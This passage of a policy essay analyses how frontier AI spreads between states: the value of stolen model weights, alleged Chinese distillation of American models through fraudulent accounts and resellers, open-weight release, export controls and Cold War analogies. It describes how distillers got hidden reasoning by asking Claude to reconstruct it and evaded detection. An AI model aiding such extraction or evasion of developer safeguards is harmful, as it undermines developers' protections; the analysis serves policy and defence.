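| 0% (no research of its own) | 12 months | After 7 months |
| 25% | 9 months | After 9 months |
| 50% | 6 months | After 14 months |
| 75% | 3 months | After 28 months |
| 90% | 1 month | After 70 months |
| 100% | None | Never |

It isn't obvious which row fits China. Its lag has averaged seven months since 2023 without growing steadily, which suggests that its laboratories have been moving about as fast as American ones. But they did so while able to see what worked for others. Just after a theft they would have nobody to follow, so they would probably slow down at first and speed up again as the gap reopened. If their speed started at half the leader's and rose steadily to match it as the lag approached seven months, the lag would be 4.4 months after 14 months and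 about six after 28. The theft would then be worth quite a bit more than if their speed stayed at half the leader's.

Delays make a stolen model worth less. If the thief needed two months to get the weights out and one more to get the model running, it would start three months behind the leader. If it then progressed at half the leader's speed, it would be seven months behind again after eight months, rather than after 14 with no delay.

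Repeated theft changes the result much more. A thief that moved at half the leader's speed and stole a new model every year would be between zero and six months behind, and three on average. A state that did no research but stole a model every six months would have the same lag. Three months is less than half of China's average lag, and a country with no frontier laboratory could achieve it if it had the chips to run what it stole. But each theft could alert the victim. If the laboratory had a 30% chance each time of noticing and shutting the thief out, the thief would have only a 34% chance of getting through three thefts unnoticed (0.7³). The planners in *AI 2027* are more pessimistic and expect perhaps one chance.

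A stolen model is worth more if it speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader's new model triples its research speed, as Agent-2 does, and a rival is seven months behind. Without a theft, the rival needs about seven months to build a similar model, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 21 months. If the rival steals the model on the first day and then works at half the leader's new speed, it makes 10.5 months' worth of progress in that time, which halves the gap. To work that fast, the rival would need enough chips to run many copies of the model and test the ideas they produce, so China's shortage of compute would limit this gain too.

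The thief could pull ahead, as Aschenbrenner feared, only if it did research faster than the leader. A country with far fewer chips probably couldn't do that unless the leader slowed down. If American laboratories halved their speed for safety reasons, a thief that had been half as fast would keep up with them indefinitely. Slowing down therefore makes good security more important, because a stolen model stays near the frontier for longer.

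A thief keeps the abilities it stole even after falling behind again, and those abilities stay dangerous until defenders have fixed the flaws the stolen model can find.

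## How far do distillation and open-weight release spread the frontier?

Distillation lets Chinese laboratories learn from an American model without stealing its weights, and American companies and security agencies accuse them of doing this on a huge scale. It probably shortens China's lag by some months, but a laboratory still has to build a strong model of its own first. Open-weight release does more for states without laboratories that can do this, because anyone with a few servers can run the models Chinese companies publish.

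### How one model learns from another

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student learned from all the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible answers. With a language model, training adjusts the student at each word to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ q(w) × log p(w)

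Here q(w) is the probability the teacher assigns to word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every word in the models' vocabulary. A customer of an online model usually sees only the word the teacher outputs, so q is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. The student then learns less from each example and needs more of them.

A company that wants to distill a competitor's model starts with a student model that has already learned language and general knowledge from trillions of words. It picks a skill, such as fixing software, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it. It sends these to the competitor's model, collects the replies, throws out the bad ones (code that doesn't run, for instance) and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

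Replies are more useful for training if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn how to work through a problem. American companies generally hide or summarise that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Anthropic's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

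The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces whatever scored well. Or the teacher can write tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on. A student trained this way isn't copying answers, and it could become better than its teacher at tasks where a computer can check the result.

The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, design or its developer's methods, and it learns little about subjects the prompts didn't cover. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't "steal" a model wholesale. The teacher's safeguards probably won't carry over either, because someone collecting answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals to help with bioweapons.

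Much distillation is ordinary. Google distills its large Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Flash versions. Academics distill commercial models for research, and companies mostly accept this as long as nobody uses the results to compete with them.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

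| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other models' answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, programming, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's activity while the distillation was still under way, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the account records behind these claims, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity on their own services.

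The government then took up the accusations. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, issued a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns and promised to share intelligence with American companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable model (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

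The most detailed official account is advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on 8 September. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

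The agencies also said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which is a much weaker charge than state sponsorship. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies only inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

The advisory is not fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's account. Both mention MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so the agencies presumably used some of Anthropic's evidence. SecureWorld reports that the agencies tied DeepSeek's campaign to its R1 and V3 models and listed GPT-5 among the teacher models. But R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 existed, so GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions.

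China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, saying they lacked any evidence and did not account for the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. The statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, also said that some Chinese models already lead the world.

In its reply to the US cybersecurity advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports disclose that they distill Chinese models. It also objected to the "unfair terms" by which American companies exclude whole countries, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to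 US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, and an American company may train on a Chinese open-weight model if the licence allows it. But neither of the ministry's statements addresses the fraudulent accounts, which are the most specific part of the charge.

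### Does distillation explain China's small lag?

If the 16.5 million exchanges Anthropic reported for the three companies yielded an average of 2,000 tokens of useful text each, the companies obtained roughly 33 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 450 times as many, so distilled text on this scale can refine a model but can't replace pretraining.

Distillation is also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price in 2025 for a strong model's output, 33 billion tokens cost about $500,000. Training on them takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (each of the model's numbers) in use. For a student that uses 50 billion parameters at a time, that is about 10²² operations, which 100 chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C could finish in four days. The copying itself therefore takes few advanced chips, although Anthropic argues that distillation at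 scale requires them. Building the student and having it practise afterwards take far more.

The low cost of distillation weakens the agencies' evidence that it is central. They infer this from the scale and organisation of the campaigns, but at these prices distillation would be worth that effort even if it saved a laboratory only a few weeks.

Toner accepts that the evidence of Chinese distillation is strong, and she thinks distillation helps. But she considers it "unlikely" to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers can follow so closely. She testified more than four months before the advisory, and the agencies may have secret evidence that she hadn't seen. Still, even they would find the benefit hard to measure, because they would need to know how good the same model would have been without the distilled data.

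The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Fable 5. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), Anthropic released Fable after 2 June. The model was offline from 12 June until at least the end of the month, and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than four weeks of public access to Fable 5 before it launched K3. That is enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build one. Moonshot allegedly used 17 other American models too, some for much longer, so the timing limits only what it could have gained from Fable 5, the best of them.

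Chinese laboratories have also developed methods that they could not have learned from a chatbot's answers. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, introduced a way to save memory by compressing the record a model keeps of the text it has processed. A few months earlier, DeepSeek had published a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power because it compares several answers to the same question instead of using a second model to judge them. Both methods predate the campaigns described in the advisory, which the agencies say began in late 2024. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin describes laboratories that have reorganised their work around scarce compute and spend much of their engineers' time adapting models to Chinese chips.

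Other Chinese research supports the agencies' account. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found a deliberate effort in Chinese technical papers to distill frontier reasoning. Some of the work is about avoiding detection, and researchers tied to the military or the defence industry did much of it. The papers suggest that interest in distillation extends beyond a few companies looking for a shortcut.

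The lag formula from the discussion of chip controls gives a rough idea of how much distillation could explain. Based on compute alone, the formula puts China nine months behind, but the actual average is seven, so distillation and everything else in China's favour would together be worth about two months. If Chinese methods were a year old, the predicted lag would be 14 months, and these advantages would be worth about seven. Two to seven months is a lot compared with the actual lag. But even if distillation accounted for all seven months, China without it would be a little over a year behind and still the United States' closest competitor.

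Distillation also depends on access to a teacher model. Anthropic has kept Mythos from the general public, so Chinese companies can't collect its outputs in the usual way. FDD nonetheless says Z.ai has deployed products with similar hacking abilities. That probably overstates the similarity, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still far behind the best closed models in cybersecurity in October. But FDD's account suggests that withholding a model slows Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

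### What defences and the law can do

A company can try to spot distillation by looking for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One such request looks innocent, and the pattern is hard to see in any single account. Anthropic's figures work out to about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

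A stricter detector would also wrongly flag more honest customers. Suppose a service has 50 million accounts, of which 24,000 are used for distillation, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 21,600 distillation accounts and flag about 50,000 innocent ones. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would make the service slower to join and harder to sell.

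Banning accounts doesn't cut off access for long, because resellers replace them within hours. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Such resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations", sell access to American models far below the official price, partly by buying flat-rate subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among customers.

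A reseller could also keep copies of the questions and answers that pass through its servers and sell them to laboratories as training data. The laboratories would never have to contact the American company, and the questions would be harder to tell from normal use because they would come from real customers. The public accusations are mainly about resold access, so nobody outside the trade knows how common such sales are.

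The agencies recommend secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, such as ones with shallower reasoning. That could be more effective than a ban, because the distiller might train on poor data for weeks before noticing. But a company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would be secretly selling them a worse product.

Kratsios argues that as defences improve, foreign developers should have "little confidence" in models built on distillation. That seems wrong about models they have already trained, because better defences can deprive a laboratory of new data but can't remove what its current model has learned. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doesn't expect the White House plan to frighten Chinese laboratories.

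The law doesn't clearly forbid Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. Distilling a model to build a competitor breaches the developer's terms of use, but an American company would struggle to enforce a contract against a laboratory in China. American copyright law offers little help because it protects only works with a human author. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether outputs can be trade secrets. Developers send outputs to anyone who pays, so any single output is hard to call secret, though a court might view millions of them differently. Charges of unauthorised access under computer-crime law may fit better because the laboratories used false accounts, but China is unlikely to hand over anyone the United States indicts.

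Just Security therefore favours sanctions. It proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so that sellers would need a licence to supply them with American technology. Officials would need only "reasonable cause" to list them. Later sanctions would target the resellers and individual researchers. If that failed, the United States would cut the companies off from its financial system. However, Chinese companies put on the list have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American industry needs.

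American laboratories are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on internet text, sometimes apparently against websites' terms. Just Security counters that the Chinese companies used fraud and that Washington has a separate interest in keeping these abilities from China's military. Those points may justify sanctions, but a company that calls copying its outputs theft might see that argument used against it in the copyright cases it is defending.

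### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of them. People copy the file to their own computers and to other download sites, and the model runs without any connection to its developer. When the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for everyone the same day. Moonshot couldn't do that with Kimi K3.1 Pro if someone found a dangerous ability in it. It could take down its own copy and change the licence for future users, but neither would affect copies already downloaded in, for example, Tehran.

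The hardware needed to run an open-weight model is within any government's reach. Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, has a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight H100s. A model three times as large would need three such servers, or 24 chips, which would cost less than $1 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed for the smuggling cases. Smugglers have moved hundreds of times that many chips in a single case. As with stolen weights, 24 chips may be enough to serve a team of hackers but not a whole population.

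By Raschka's calculation for K3.1 Pro, a country with no AI laboratory can now have a model about three months behind the best closed ones. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in October (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), giving anyone who downloads them roughly the hacking ability of last spring's best closed models. Those users can also escape the developer's safeguards, as someone who stole the weights could.

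Published weights also remove most of the obstacles to distillation. Anyone who has them can read all of the teacher's probabilities, as Google's researchers did in 2015, and nobody can ban their account. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable 5's outputs, some of Fable's abilities have already passed to everyone who has K3.

Chinese companies choose to publish their model weights because it wins them users abroad. Nearly 200 American startups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, according to the Commerce Ministry's July statement. Open-weight release differs from smuggling and theft because the Chinese government could end most of it at the frontier on its own.

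### Beijing considers controls of its own

In July 2026 it emerged that China's Commerce Ministry had spent the previous month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released. Officials also raised the idea of making leaks and theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

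Chinese officials seem to have had several reasons. They were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos to attack Chinese systems, which made China's own strongest models look more like assets to guard. They also wanted to keep companies and technology out of foreign hands, and in April had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup founded in China. FDD adds a concern about what people might do with Chinese models that have strong hacking skills once anyone, including China's enemies, could download them.

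The rules China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed on 16 October were milder than the July talks had suggested. They would cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already public and leave out access through websites and apps (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

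The draft would still let Beijing stop a release. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) explains that the draft would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. A ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code could matter more, since any model that is very good at programming can probably write malicious code. Whether a future Kimi or GLM could go abroad would depend on how officials applied these terms.

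Beijing is letting releases continue for now. An account tied to state television said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration and could publish and license their models abroad, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, more than two weeks after the draft appeared. If Beijing stopped future releases, other countries would keep every model they had already downloaded. Those with no research of their own would then fall another month behind each month, unless an American or European company published a better model.

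## Have determined states been kept from strategic technologies before?

Since 1945, governments have often delayed a major power that wanted a strategic technology, but rarely stopped one. They have had more success with weaker states. People usually compare AI with nuclear weapons, though the Cold War embargo on computers may be a better guide.

### The Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944 to 1946 and passed its secrets to Moscow. He described the design of the plutonium bomb and a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists didn't know about because they had no samples to test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design, as the historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

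Earlier intelligence had much less effect. In October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, seems to have suspected a trick. In May 1945 the project's leaders were still asking for only about 400 more staff. Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

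Uranium was the scarce input for the Soviet bomb project, as chips are for AI. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wanted 200 tonnes of uranium metal and started with 700 grams of powder, according to Medvedev (2015), in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. The United States had secured the main mines in the Belgian Congo, South Africa and Canada, and in December 1945 the head of its bomb project claimed control of about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first reactor. Prospectors then found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. American control of the known mines could only delay the Soviet Union, because other deposits existed.

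Most estimates suggest that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme between one and two years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) told Congress that Fuchs and three others had advanced the programme by at least 18 months, though it accepted that the Soviet Union could have succeeded unaided. Georgy Flerov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, put the saving at one or two years at most (Salon, *The Spy Who Changed Everything*, 2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can work out the figure, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves.

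The first Soviet nuclear test came just over four years after the first American one. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, the gap would otherwise have been five to six years, so spying cut it by a fifth to a third. Most of the remaining time went into producing plutonium, which spies could not supply.

Soviet physicists took less time to match the hydrogen bomb and, as far as anyone knows, did so without stealing the design. The United States tested its first full-scale design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an equivalent three years later. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists worked out the decisive idea themselves, although American tests had shown them that very large explosions were possible.

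American secrecy may still have been useful. Wellerstein says the better-informed generals wanted to make a Soviet bomb slower and more expensive to build, and never expected to prevent one forever.

### Why there are nine nuclear states and not 25

In a 1960 election debate, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment (2003)). Only five had tested one by then. In March 1963, as president, he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s (Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

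Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces. McNamara estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one. These are some of his estimates, with what happened later:

| Country | Years to a first test, as of 1963 | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
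| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built a bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Did weapons research, then stopped |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had weapons by the late 1960s, by most accounts |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built a bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built a bomb |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, and both refused |

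Ability alone was a poor guide to which states would build nuclear weapons. Canada could have tested a bomb before India or Israel but didn't want one. Pakistan and North Korea, which later built bombs, aren't in McNamara's table. The intelligence agencies were less alarmed than Kennedy. Three months after his warning, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) predicted no widespread proliferation in the next ten years.

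In declassified estimates collected by the National Security Archive, analysts thought that agreements and test bans could restrain nuclear programmes but couldn't stop a determined government from starting one. They may well have been right, but few governments were that determined, so the world didn't end up with 25 nuclear states. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the advantages and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it.

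American policy changed those incentives. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections of their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty gave governments some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it.

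The main nuclear exporters tightened their controls after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two ways to make material for a bomb.

Security guarantees gave allies less reason to build their own nuclear weapons and gave Washington leverage. When South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to reconsider its support, and Seoul cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington also made Taiwan stop its weapons work more than once, the last time in 1988. Both relied on the United States for their defence, so losing its support was a serious threat.

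Washington had no such leverage over China. The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear help around 1960. American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites, either alone or jointly with Moscow. Moscow refused, and the White House decided that the danger of a Chinese bomb didn't justify the risks of acting alone. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### How Pakistan and North Korea got through

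Pakistan had strong reasons to match India. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later became prime minister, said Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb. In 1975 A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, returned from a job in the Dutch uranium-enrichment industry with stolen centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan bought many of those parts from European companies, often as separate components that export rules didn't clearly cover. China also helped with the weapon's design.

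American intelligence warned in 1966 that the superpowers might put other goals ahead of nonproliferation. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1979, but restored the aid when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, though it could probably have built one about a decade earlier.

North Korea made plutonium for a bomb in a reactor that ran on natural uranium, so it didn't need to enrich any. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. A deal with the United States froze the reactor from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections had exposed a problem 14 years before the test, but other governments couldn't agree on a response that was strong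 enough and whose risks they would accept.

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. Libya also received bomb designs, but was still far from making enough enriched uranium for a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003. Pakistan had turned similar designs into a working industry because it had more engineers and spent decades on the project. Copied technology helps a country much more if it can already do most of the work itself.

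If we call a state "determined" only after it succeeds, the claim that determined states always succeed becomes true by definition. South Korea wanted a bomb but didn't build one, because it wanted American protection more. If it had built one in 1980, people would probably cite it as proof that nobody can stop a determined state.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed.

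The programme grew to 40 to 50 sites, many of them run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants could have started making agents within a year of an order, with a combined output of thousands of tons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. They learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

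The denials continued even then. American and British officials raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, told a Biopreparat official who brought him a draft denial that he knew "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). Russia agreed to inspections in 1992, but its negotiators obstructed them until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

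The lack of inspections also meant that the United States, which obeyed the treaty, had no reliable way to prove that it had given up its offensive programme in 1969. It had also used disinformation to tell Soviet intelligence that the programme was continuing in secret, though Leitenberg doubts that this caused the Soviet violation.

The Soviet Union also learned from technical details that American officials had carelessly published. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the earlier American programme. Ending a programme doesn't withdraw knowledge that has already spread, just as deleting an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded.

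The case is strong evidence against trusting a major power's promise about an activity it can hide in ordinary-looking laboratories. It is much weaker evidence against agreements with inspections, because this agreement had none.

### The embargo on computers

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on their exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Its lists covered weapons technology, computers, microelectronics and much else, and the committee lasted until 1994, according to The Insider.

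The Soviet Union never caught up in computing. Asia Times cites estimates that Soviet electronics were at least seven years behind by the mid-1980s, despite heavy investment and spying. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, a seven-year lag meant Soviet chips had about one-eleventh as many transistors (1/2^3.5).

A great deal of technology still leaked. By 1982 the CIA was warning that Soviet and East European spies had acquired enough American technology to create a significant threat to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The agency expected them to try harder to get computers, software, and complete processes and equipment for making chips for military use. Front companies bought computers legally in the West and smuggled them east. Punishment could be light. After a Californian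 company exported more than $800,000 worth of data-processing equipment to Poland and other restricted countries in 1974, its president paid a $10,000 fine and lost his export rights for five years (Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions*). In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

Allies also wanted to sell computers. In *Computers and the Cold War*, the historian Frank Cain describes how Washington kept Britain in CoCom by letting it export slower computers while strictly controlling faster ones. Today's chip controls use similar performance limits and face similar commercial pressure.

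Copying helped the Soviet Union get computers but probably also kept it behind. In the late 1960s it chose to copy IBM's System/360, which had been on sale since the middle of the decade. This gave it access to a lot of existing software, but the first copies appeared only in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The work also occupied Soviet engineers who might have developed their own designs.

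It is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Soviet factories had little competition and weak incentives to improve their products, so they would surely have trailed without an embargo. CoCom's members relaxed their controls on China much further than on the Soviet Union, and Asia Times says this access helped China build a significant industry of its own. But China was also opening its economy to markets at the time, so looser controls can't explain all of that growth.

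The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it was still behind in computers after four decades. A country with a basic atomic bomb is a nuclear power even if others have better bombs, but to keep up in computers it has to build much better ones every few years. Frontier AI is more like computers in this respect.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

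AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, it has no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium, and its value rises gradually with performance. Even the crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly worse AI model is usually only slightly less useful. On this view, export controls can only delay AI's spread.

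The claim about inputs is open to dispute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for decades, so a country cut off from new chips falls behind even if it keeps its old ones. The Soviet Union could find more uranium by prospecting, whereas China has to invent or copy the machines that make advanced chips.

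Chip controls may still be useful even if some chips are smuggled. Khan's customers evaded nuclear controls for years, but the controls still made their programmes slower and more expensive.

The critics have a stronger case on copying. Fuchs could send Moscow a design but not the plutonium, whereas someone who steals model weights gets the finished product. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

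Commercial demand also makes AI harder to control. Few companies ever wanted highly enriched uranium, but millions of businesses want AI, and chipmakers earn a great deal by supplying them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. An inspector can check whether a power station's fuel is going into weapons, but a bank and an army can use the same chips on the same day.

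Because AI changes so quickly, a short delay can matter more than it would have during the Cold War. At the growth rates used earlier for chip controls, more compute and better methods together give about a 13-fold gain each year, so a country seven months behind trails by a factor of about 4.5 (13^(7/12)). At one doubling every two years, Soviet chipmakers would have had to be more than four years behind to trail by as much. The comparison is crude, because ten times the compute doesn't make a model ten times as useful. But it suggests that China's lag matters more than it sounds, and that a rival can reach today's capabilities very soon.

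AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear test but easier to detect than biological weapons research. American aircraft picked up fallout from the Soviet test within days, while training a model releases nothing similar. But a large training run needs huge data centres. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can find a site like that, though they can't show what its chips are computing. Running a stolen model takes much less equipment, which a government could hide in an ordinary data centre.

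Hatz replies to the critics that differences can make a comparison useful, since we also learn something from seeing that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. She also cites Toby Ord's work on the spying at Los Alamos. Ord concludes that even with Los Alamos's level of security, key ideas would leak and rival AI projects would stay close behind, so developers shouldn't count on a long lead for safety research.

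That is a sounder use of nuclear history than treating the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for keeping China from AI. The treaty didn't remove nuclear weapons from any major power that already had them. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. The closest parallel today would be the United States and China working together to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, but Chinese labs are still publishing models that any country can download.

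## Does China's government want the frontier as much as the assumption supposes?

Until recently, China's government probably did not want the frontier as much as the assumption supposes, though this is less certain at the end of 2026. China's leaders want powerful AI, but in their plans and budgets they have put wide use, independence from foreign suppliers and Communist Party control ahead of building the world's most capable model. Several Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than their government.

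Nobody has to stop a state that isn't trying to reach the frontier, just as nobody had to stop Canada from building a nuclear bomb. China is far more interested in AI than Canada was in the bomb, but a government content to stay some months behind has little reason to pay for a crash programme, or to use one of its few top-priority spying operations to steal a model's weights. It may do both if it starts to feel threatened.

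### What Beijing's plans and budgets put first

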